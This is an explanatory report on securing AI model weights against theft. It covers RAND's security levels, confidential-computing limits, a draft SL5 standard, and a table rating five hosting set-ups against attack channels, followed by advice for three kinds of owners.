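*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND, defines five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should stop the most capable states when stealing the model is one of their top priorities. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the levels draw on a list of 38 kinds of attack. No laboratory has published its own level, but the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were between levels 2 and 3.

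For levels 4 and 5, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, with three conditions:

- The TEE must protect against physical attacks.
- The TEE must generate and store the key that encrypts the weights.
- Auditors must approve the code that runs inside it.

Today's products don't meet the condition on physical attacks, since AMD and Intel exclude attacks through devices on the memory bus from those their TEEs are meant to stop. RAND also judged in its report that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years, according to SecurityWeek.

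The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, is turning level 5 into detailed requirements. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft covers training and use inside the laboratory, on a network with no outside connection, so it doesn't describe how to sell access to a model over the internet.

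The weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only approved, signed software. Each enclave must be in a single building. A physical limit on outgoing data slows theft of the weights even if every other defence fails. If the limit were one megabit per second, copying a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take about six months.

The limit doesn't apply to radio waves, so the draft also requires shielded racks and follows US government rules for rooms that hold classified information. Only people with the highest internal clearance may enter without an escort, and nobody may work there alone. An ordinary dedicated host in a public cloud would not qualify, because it is on a connected network and the provider's technicians can access it.

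The draft's requirements also go beyond what current GPUs offer. The GPU should control access to its own memory, encrypt its links to other GPUs and resist tampering with its cores and memory. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs fall short because their memory isolation depends on a TEE in the CPU. A design without this dependence would protect the weights from CPU attacks such as Staleus, provided the weights were still encrypted when they reached the GPU. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, works this way. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new security hardware takes years to develop, and they don't know whether suitable GPUs will be ready in time. They also haven't settled how much shielding the racks need or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

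### Five set-ups compared

The table below uses the evidence on each attack to rate how well five ways of running a model defend against it. "Stopped" means no published attack succeeds on a fully patched machine. "Reduced" means the attacker needs more access or obtains less information, and "open" means the set-up does little against the attack.

The first three set-ups have no TEE or memory encryption. The confidential VM has a confidential GPU to itself but shares its server with other customers. The last set-up is a reserved server with a confidential VM and GPU. Its owner runs the hypervisor and keeps a list of approved processors. The site is shielded, and nobody enters it alone.

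| Attacker and channel | Shared VM | Dedicated host | Bare metal | Confidential VM with GPU | Dedicated and confidential, guarded site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour timing shared hardware | Open | Stopped | Stopped | Reduced | Stopped |
| Neighbour escaping through a hypervisor bug | Open | Stopped | Stopped | Reduced | Stopped |
| Administrator reading memory | Open | Open | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
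| Hypervisor watching pages and instructions | Open | Open | Reduced | Open | Reduced |
| Altered firmware or management controller | Open | Open | Open | Reduced | Reduced |
| Thief with a removed memory module | Open | Open | Open | Stopped | Stopped |
| Device on the memory bus | Open | Open | Open | Reduced | Reduced |
| Probe or antenna near the chip | Open | Open | Open | Open | Reduced |
| Another machine posing as the server | Open | Open | Open | Reduced | Reduced |
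| Malicious library in the model's own software | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Customer timing the answers | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

An open channel doesn't always put the weights at risk. Watching a large language model's pages, for instance, mostly exposes its users' text.

Much of the improvement in the last column comes from the guarded site. Moving a confidential VM from a shared server to a reserved one in the same data centre would change only the two rows about neighbours. The owner's hypervisor improves the row on pages and instructions, and the guards and shielding reduce physical attacks.

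### Three owners

A company that has fine-tuned an open model needs to protect only a small adapter and perhaps its users' text. Its model may fit on one GPU, so reserving a whole server could multiply its costs. A confidential VM with its own GPU is a better first choice, because it protects against both neighbours and the provider's staff. The main remaining risk is a slow leak, which could be enough to copy a small adapter. The provider's key service is probably good enough if the company worries mainly about outsiders, but if it worries about the provider, it has to keep the key somewhere else.

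A laboratory that runs its largest model in a rented cloud already fills whole servers, so single tenancy adds little to its bill. Its main concern is the provider and anyone who can hack or coerce the provider. It should use bare metal where possible, run its own hypervisor, and run the model in confidential VMs on top of it. It should keep the key service outside the provider's control and release the key only to listed processors with current firmware. The provider's technicians can still reach the hardware, so the laboratory should also ask for a locked cage and a rule that nobody with access to the cage can change the servers' firmware. Even then, the set-up would fall short of level 5.

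Weights are hardest to protect when a laboratory places them on a customer's premises, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list as one use of confidential computing. The customer controls the building, the firmware and the hypervisor, and can spend months on an attack. Single tenancy doesn't help, because the only tenant is the possible thief. The TEE is the main barrier left, and the customer can try the physical attacks that TEE makers exclude from their threat models.

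A customer's own certificate that its site is secure would prove little. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an independent authority could vouch for the machines there, using tamper-evident enclosures and records of any intrusion. But detecting a break-in afterwards doesn't recover stolen weights, so the enclosure would have to erase the keys as soon as someone opened it. Even that wouldn't stop an attacker from picking up signals with an antenna outside. Until GPUs and servers resist physical attacks, a laboratory should place on a customer's premises only models whose theft it could tolerate.
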